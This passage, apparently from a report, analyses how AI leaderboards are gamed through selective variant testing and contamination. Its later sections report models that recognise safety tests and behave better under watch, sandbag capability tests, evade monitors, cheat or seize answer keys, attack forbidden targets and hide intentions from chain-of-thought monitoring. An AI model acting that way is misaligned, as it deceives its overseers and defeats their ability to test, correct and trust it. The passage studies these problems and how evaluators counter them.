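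New votes separate a variant's real advantage from its luck, because only the real advantage carries over to them. If the leaderboard pools 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, about three fifths of the boost from luck remains. Counting only the new votes removes it.

Even the real part of the advantage is only an advantage in winning votes on Arena, so it matters to readers only as far as they want what Arena's voters want. Unequal access to testing matters too, because a developer who tests one variant must have a true lead of about 12 points to match a rival who tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the highest-scoring one. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. Arena replied that a policy published in March 2024 let any developer test as many variants as its capacity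 allowed. But Arena also promised to say this explicitly in a future version of the policy, so the option may well have been open to every developer without many knowing about it.

### Training for the voters

Private testing also gives developers data, because those who serve a model from their own computers see every prompt that Arena sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of the battles in a day, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

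Arena disputed an early figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about how models are labeled. The paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding open-weight models brings the share to 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps a model by training three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, in which an AI judges answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts, and on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

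| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against a rival model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model improved greatly on prompts like Arena's but not on the exam. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human votes, so the experiment does not measure gains on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate almost perfectly with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

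Even a leaderboard that collects new prompts every day repeats some of them, which makes it easier to train for. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. The mix of prompts also changes over longer periods, with English falling from more than 80% in 2023 to nearly half by early 2025. A model that Arena has retired keeps a rating based on the old mix. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

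A shared benchmark may also make models more alike, because it can lead rival developers to invest in the same capabilities. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) identifies this effect, which works against the incentive to specialise that competition usually creates.

A scoring rule can reward the wrong thing. Arena now ranks AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and one of its scores measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena replaced this rule in September 2026 because, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got things right the first time earned no credit. The adaptive tests that rewarded deliberate failure gave job candidates the same kind of incentive.

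### What Arena's rules allow now

Arena has accepted some of the criticism. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Since September 2025 it has tagged every model that was tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has "enough" new votes. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

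Arena has not adopted the two main recommendations, to limit private variants and to publish all their scores. Its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. A newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Both versions require at least 1,000 votes for a stable rating, although most models get more.

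Arena's rules are stricter once a model is public. The developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. If Arena ranks a model shortly before its release, the developer must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the entry if that turns out to be false. The Llama 4 entry would have broken this rule.

Arena sells evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks. This doesn't show that it favours its customers, but it gives Arena a reason to avoid rules they would dislike, such as a requirement to publish the scores of abandoned variants.

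Developers and their supporters can also attack the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes several ways:

- Voters can work out which model is which and vote strategically.
- A developer can enter an extra model that ranks between his own and a rival's.
- Users can choose prompts on which the favoured model does well.

Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity. In September 2025, it also began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Such a filter does not catch someone who votes honestly on carefully chosen prompts.

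### When variants make the same mistakes

On a fixed benchmark, all variants answer the same questions, and variants of one model tend to get the same ones wrong, so one is less likely to beat the others by luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 similar variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

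The relevant similarity between variants is between the scores used to rank them. In one family of models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 between variants across all answers, but when they resampled the questions, the correlation between the variants' final scores was only 0.46. The final score was an equally weighted average of two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions and the other with 1,319. Because of the equal weighting, the smaller, noisier benchmark caused 91% of the chance variation in the average. An operator who combines benchmarks this way can reduce the effect of luck with the fewest new questions by adding them to the smallest benchmark.

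Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore asked how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being statistically convincing. They applied this test to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average on six benchmarks. Of 394 leads by one model over the next, 391 were too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one variant. One of the other three was no longer convincing if the developer might have tested three variants. On a board like this, most neighbouring models are effectively tied, and hidden variants matter only for the few clear leads.

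### How to detect contamination

The simplest way to look for contamination is to ask the model to recite the test. OpenAI automated this for an audit published in February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It gave GPT-5 the description and solution of each task and 15 turns to get another model to reveal details that only a model that had seen the task would know. A judge model graded the answers, and a second check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed the details itself. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task and its solution when given only the task's identification number.

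Reciting a solution proves that a model has seen it, but a model may also have learned from solutions it can't recite. Another warning sign is success at a task that is nearly impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such tasks. In one, the hidden check required a setting called "edit_only", which the task didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting and the software version that had introduced it.

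Neither method measures how many points contamination adds. To estimate that, an evaluator can write new questions and compare scores on the old and new sets, much as researchers compared cars on the road with cars in the laboratory. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old questions and 65% on the new ones. An older model, trained before either set existed, scores 70% and 66%, so the new questions are about 4 points harder. The other 11 points of the first model's gap could come from contamination, training to the format of the old questions, or both.

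### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 public software projects. The model gets the code and a description of a bug, and it solves the problem if its fix passes tests it can't see. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 with the help of software engineers, and developers soon used the results to advertise new models.

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and advised others to do the same. One of its two reasons was contamination. The problems and their solutions were on public websites that developers use for training, and every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce a solution or an exact detail of the description for some tasks. Brand and Denain, in a review for the research group Epoch AI, also rate the contamination risk as high.

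The other reason was that many tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had not reliably solved and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, a test might require a function name that the task description never mentioned. If no honest model could solve any of these 82, the highest honest score on the benchmark would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Models could therefore gain much of the remaining score mainly by remembering the answers.

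OpenAI's models compete on SWE-bench, so the company has an interest in which tests people use. But its evidence of faults in the benchmark included its own models, and others have found different faults. The evaluator METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review proposed code changes (PRs) that had passed its tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have accepted many of them.

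OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, which had less contamination, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that rejected good repairs, while others had tests so weak that incomplete repairs could pass.

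### Comparing the repairs

The operator of a leaderboard has several ways to make it more reliable.

| Repair | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit private variants | Developers get less feedback before release | They may test through partners or elsewhere |
| Publish every score | Developers must reveal unreleased products | The best score is still inflated |
| Count only votes cast after release | The ranking comes later | Developers can still train for the voters |
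| The Ladder algorithm | Small real improvements stay hidden | It fails if the answers have leaked |
| Hidden questions | Outsiders can't check their quality | Developers may see them when the test runs |
| Refreshed questions | Experts must keep writing them | Difficulty changes between versions |
| Tests run by the evaluator | The evaluator pays for staff and computing | Scores depend on the evaluator's set-up |

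#### Limits and publication

Singh and colleagues suggest allowing each developer at most three private variants at a time. If the variants are equally good, testing three instead of 27 reduces the average inflation from 2.0 standard errors to 0.85. The limit has to apply to the company rather than each model, since outsiders can't verify which model a code name belongs to. It also has to cover the whole period before a release, or the developer can test three variants every month.

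Publishing all of a developer's scores lets readers judge how much to discount the best one, though it doesn't lower that score. A rating of 1400 means less if 26 sister models got between 1370 and 1398. Without the other scores, readers can't tell a developer who tested once from one who withheld 26 results, the problem described in the previous section.

For a leaderboard based on votes, the most direct way to correct for luck is to count only votes cast after a model's release. This removes the advantage of choosing a variant with a lucky score, however many variants the developer tested, and it doesn't reveal the developer's abandoned models. Arena has shown that it can recalculate a rating from later votes, as it did for Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards in July 2026, although the changelog gives no reason.

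These rules don't stop a developer from openly releasing near-copies of a model, each with its own chance of a lucky rating. Hays and colleagues propose asking each developer to rank his own models. If the votes contradict his ranking, all the models concerned get the lowest of their ratings. Suppose he enters two copies, A and B, and ranks A first. If the votes give A 1200 and B 1215, both get 1200. If they give A 1215 and B 1200, both ratings stand. In both cases his top rating is the one the votes gave A, so the copy gains him almost nothing. Hays and colleagues prove that any remaining advantage shrinks as votes accumulate. The method covers only models that the developer submits for ranking, so it doesn't help against variants that he tested privately and dropped.

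#### The Ladder algorithm

Developers can learn about a benchmark's secret answers from their scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who knows none of the answers submits 400 sets of random guesses. About half score slightly above 50%. He keeps those, reverses every answer in the rest, and then submits the majority answer to each question. This gets him about 69% on the leaderboard, although he would still get about 50% on new questions.

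Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm in 2015 to prevent this. It works as follows:

1. The operator keeps the answers secret and chooses a step size, for example 5 percentage points.
2. A developer submits a model, and the operator calculates its score privately.
3. If the score exceeds the best displayed score by more than one step, the operator rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and displays it as the new best.
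4. Otherwise, the operator displays the old best score again and reveals nothing else.

Few or none of the 400 random guesses would change the displayed score, so the developer would learn almost nothing from them. The step also keeps a lucky result from raising the displayed score. If 27 equally good variants each have a true score of 70%, their best score on 1,000 questions will be at most about 73%, so the displayed score stays at 70%. But a new model with a true score of 74% gets no credit either, which is a serious drawback when the leading models are only a few points apart.

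*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that the Ladder algorithm aims to give an accurate score only for the best model so far, not for every submission. The algorithm is reliable because this aim is narrower than an ordinary leaderboard's. The paper also extends the problem to leaderboards where users choose how much weight to give each of several criteria. The Ladder doesn't suit Arena, which has no fixed answers to protect. It also doesn't detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers beats the old score by a wide margin, and the algorithm counts that as an improvement.

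#### Hidden and refreshed questions

Hiding the questions makes them harder to memorise, but the evaluator still has to give them to the model. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record the whole test the first time someone uses it. The evaluator can get the developer to promise not to, or run the model on her own machines if the developer will hand it over. Secrecy also makes the evaluator's work harder to check. OpenAI found the broken tasks in both coding benchmarks because it could read them. The same faults in a private benchmark might go unnoticed for years, so it needs an outside auditor who can see the questions.

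For benchmarks that have to be public, OpenAI recommends protecting the files with passwords and adding canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find the files and remove them from their training data. Canary strings work only if the developer wants to remove the files.

New questions are a better protection, but they are expensive. For the GDPval benchmark, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, which OpenAI says takes a lot of resources. An operator can limit the cost by replacing only part of the test at a time. She can then use the remaining old questions to adjust for differences in difficulty between versions, provided she first checks them for contamination.

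Combining many tasks may make targeted training harder to plan. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each task as a voter and training for it as a bribe. It proves that when a leaderboard ranks models by their average win rate across tasks, this manipulation is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. But this result concerns the worst case, and a developer doesn't need an optimal plan to gain a few places, so approximate methods may be enough.

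#### Tests run by the evaluator

When developers report their own results, they can choose the instructions, the software tools and the number of attempts. An independent evaluator can use the same set-up for everyone. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how Epoch runs the benchmark of that name. Epoch gives the model no internet access and deletes the project's history after the date of the bug, because that history includes the human solution. It uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the others don't run reliably on its machines.

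These precautions stop a model from looking up the answer during the test, but not from remembering it, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI's set-up also affects the scores. When it upgraded its tools and raised its limits in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher, so it gave the test a new version number and retested the most important models. An evaluator who doesn't do this will mistake better tools for better models. She also can't assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as in ordinary use, which the next section discusses.

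### Where the falsification model fits

The developer is the agent, the operator is the designer, and readers are the receivers, who can't see how much selection went into a score. If every developer tested 27 variants, all ratings would be inflated by a similar amount, and readers could subtract it. The ranking is distorted because developers differ in their access, money and willingness to test variants, which together make up their gaming ability.

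Selective submission differs from falsification in what the agent controls. In the falsification model, he chooses exactly which input to fake. On a leaderboard, he tests several variants, whose scores depend partly on chance, and publishes the best. Each extra variant helps him less than the one before. With 3,000 votes per variant, testing 10 variants instead of one gains him about 10 points, and testing 17 more gains him only another 3. Every published result is genuine, so the theory of withheld results describes his behaviour better.

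A ranking also has no pass mark to raise. The closest remedy from earlier sections is the lottery among nearly equal applicants, which removed their reason to spend resources on outdoing each other. A leaderboard operator could similarly show models as tied unless the evidence separates them. A developer would then gain nothing from three lucky points unless they moved the model into a higher group. Hays and colleagues report that Arena did not allow ties as of March 2026.

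Training for a benchmark can bring real improvement, as exam practice can for a pupil, but the basic model leaves this out. A chatbot trained on Arena's prompts may give better answers to people who ask similar things.

Contamination doesn't fit the model's assumption that falsification takes effort and honesty doesn't. A developer who trains on large parts of the public internet has to work to keep the test out of the training data, and can contaminate an AI model without intending to or knowing it. A penalty for deliberate cheating won't deter accidental contamination. A public benchmark with old questions is therefore close to the case where falsification is effortless and hidden, which ruins every test. The operator has to change those conditions, either by writing questions that no AI model has seen or by measuring the contamination and publishing it with the score.

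## Testing AI systems that can recognise a test

On a leaderboard, the developer distorts the result. An AI model can also do this itself, if it works out that it is being tested and acts differently from how it would in ordinary use. This matters most in safety testing, which developers use to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. As Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains, a safety evaluation in the strict sense measures a model's propensity to cause harm. Other tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking. A model can distort these results in three ways:

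- It can behave better than usual in a test of propensity.
- It can score low on purpose in a test of capability, which researchers call sandbagging.
- It can get a score without doing the task, for instance by finding the answers.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that recognised emissions tests. A model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

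### Behaving better during a test

Evaluators mostly look for signs of recognition in a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the outside evaluator Apollo Research, which put the model in six scenarios designed to bring out deception or sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that because Astra recognised tests so often, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

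How much an evaluator should correct a test result depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of every 1,000 ordinary sessions, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, the evaluator sees 1 case per 1,000 and can correct the figure by doubling it. If it recognises 99%, she sees 1 case in 50,000 and would have to multiply by 100. The model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises tests, since Anthropic found in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 did not always mention in writing that it was aware of being tested. Doubling also fails if the model mostly recognises the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave.

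Anthropic examines a model's internal states to detect when it recognises a test without saying so. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model used evidence from those states to score audit transcripts from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice. The score was 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that criticises Anthropic for doing little to estimate whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

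An experimenter can measure the effect of recognising a test by telling the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the researcher added one line to a task with a forbidden shortcut, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 7% of the time instead of 34%. The rate for the slightly older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

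Anthropic suppressed internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to a sense that the situation was fake. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

### When recognition changes nothing or makes behaviour worse

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use. In both settings, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending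 on whether the stated purpose was correct.

This fits peralice's result better than it first appears. The added line partly revealed the purpose by mentioning that the benchmark measured behaviour. But the same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, so the effect also depends on the model.

Recognising a test may encourage bad behaviour. In tests for OpenAI's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are simulated, these runs are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations.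 However, the institute notes that in past security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their limits. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction, so an evaluator can't correct for it by a fixed amount. She can instead try to make the test harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes removing identifying details from real conversations and letting the new model continue them. OpenAI did this for Astra with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Serious misbehaviour occurred in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

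The simulated runs resembled real ones closely but not perfectly. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When another model had to pick the real run out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. The improvement therefore isn't explained by cases where the models said they recognised a test.

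These were routine engineering tasks, though. A developer can't replay ordinary work to learn what a model would do with a rare chance to cause great harm, because such chances rarely appear in the records. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR was unsure whether highly realistic simulations would be feasible for such testing. It was firmer than Hsu and Arnesen, stating that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and do behave better.

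### Scoring low on purpose

OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform in a test, could evade monitors built to detect this. OpenAI admits, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Detection is especially hard for monitors that have access only to a model's actions, because a deliberate failure can look the same as a genuine one.

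Evaluators need to know how often a model underperforms without being told to, but these experiments measure only its ability to underperform. The AI Security Institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, which is mildly reassuring, but sabotaging research is not the same as hiding a capability.

Raising a test's threshold guards against inflated scores, but it makes falsification easier for a model that scores low on purpose. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that solves at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks. A model that can solve 75% would have to lower its score by just over 15 percentage points to avoid the safeguards. If the threshold were raised to 70%, it would have to lower its score by just over 5.

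Applying the earlier theory in reverse would mean lowering the mark, perhaps to 40%. This helps only if failing on purpose gets harder as the score drops. In the adaptive tests described earlier, candidates could freely fail any task. If a model can do the same, it can score zero and avoid safeguards wherever the mark is set. Meanwhile, honest models that score between 40% and 60% would get safeguards they don't need. They could avoid these safeguards only by underperforming too, which is the counterpart of productive falsification, and a safety regulator could not want that.

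When a model can recognise a test, its results give only one-sided evidence of its capability. If it solves a hard task honestly, it has the capability, even if it fails on other occasions. If it fails, the evaluator learns little unless she can rule out sandbagging. She therefore has good reason to try many prompts and settings and judge the model by its best honest performance, although the same practice makes leaderboards misleading.

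### Getting a score without doing the task

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

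| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

None of the three ways of counting cheating is clearly right. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not treat any of the figures as a robust measurement, and instead concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

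A model can also seek out the answers to a test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the benchmark and obtained its answer key. Unlike contamination, this happens during the test.

To measure AI systems' inclination to cheat, OpenAI planted a second, forbidden target next to some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark. At maximum effort, and without the safeguards used in normal service, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

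Such a large improvement is hard to interpret. Ten weeks before Astra's release, METR had warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults than Sol, because they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Serious flags fell by about half in the simulated coding work, which suggests that Astra's improvement is real but smaller than the fall from 55.4% to zero implies. Fable 5.2's results also call for caution, because it cheated far less than earlier models on peralice's tests with planted shortcuts but still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with accidental flaws.

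### Access as a form of detection

A receiver who can see how much falsification went into a grade can give that grade less weight. For AI models, the evidence of falsification comes from transcripts, training data, internal states and records of ordinary use, all of which the developer controls. Apollo gave its own results less weight after reading Astra's reasoning. It could compare how often Astra recognised a test only with the rate for GPT-5.5, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. METR argues that an ordinary test before release can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading the monitors, since that requires deep access to the developer's systems.

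The terms of an evaluator's access can limit what the public learns. METR examined Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. Both sides understood that the review was only for confidentiality, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

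In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto their conclusions.

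METR published two reports on Anthropic three weeks later. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In its review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR's access thus led to a published finding less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own report, though outsiders can't check all the reasons for it.

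OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the three sets of terms.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | Block anything that depends on non-public information | Whatever depends only on public information |
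| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether there were redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request delays | Independent reports within an agreed scope |

The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets an evaluator tell readers that something is missing. Readers still can't assume the worst, as buyers do when a seller hides a result he is known to have, because developers also have innocent reasons for secrecy. Someone must then decide which redactions to mention. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR decided this itself, and some supporting details were removed without a note. METR also let companies leave the pilot without public notice, which allows the same selection as letting them keep a rating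 unpublished. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the pilot's design.

Compulsory audits would remove that option. Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the public learns from these audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and who can suppress a finding.

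### Where the analogy fails

In the economic model, the agent wants approval whatever his state. A developer roughly fits this description, but an AI model may not. Hsu and Arnesen's six models did worse in tests than in real use, which an agent seeking approval would not do. Their behaviour depended on what they took the test to be about, which they sometimes got wrong. Devaluation can therefore deter a developer, who loses customers or permission to release when a result counts for less. It deters an AI model only if the model acts to avoid the same losses, and nobody has shown that models do so consistently.

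The cost of falsification to an AI model is also unknown. A designer can infer something about a teacher's or a carmaker's costs from how they respond to higher stakes, because she roughly knows what passing is worth to them. She doesn't know what passing is worth to an AI model, so she can't infer its costs in the same way. Experiments show that models can underperform when instructed to, but they don't show what would stop a model from doing so.

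If a model can falsify its behaviour without effort or penalty and nobody can see it doing so, the result from the opening section applies and no test of behaviour is informative. But that result assumes the agent always knows it is being tested, and a model sometimes fails to recognise a test. The designer can therefore try to make the test look like ordinary work, an option the pass-mark theory doesn't include.

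The most important difference is that training a model against a detector changes the model itself, whereas a fine changes what a carmaker does but not its underlying costs. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and a detector catches 60 of them. After training, the detector catches 6. That count is consistent with a model that now cheats in only 10 runs, but also with one that still cheats in 100 and has become ten times as hard to catch.

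METR praised OpenAI for not training against Sol's chain of thought, since such training would push a model to conceal its intentions. But avoiding it may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra was under no significant direct pressure of this kind, yet the model's control over its chain of thought grew during training, and its reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models.

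An evaluator can partly protect herself by keeping a second detector that the developer never uses to train the model or to choose between versions. If the first detector's count drops from 60 to 6 while the second's barely changes, the model has probably learned to evade the first detector and is still cheating. If both counts drop, she has better evidence that the model has really improved, provided the two detectors don't miss the same kinds of cheating.
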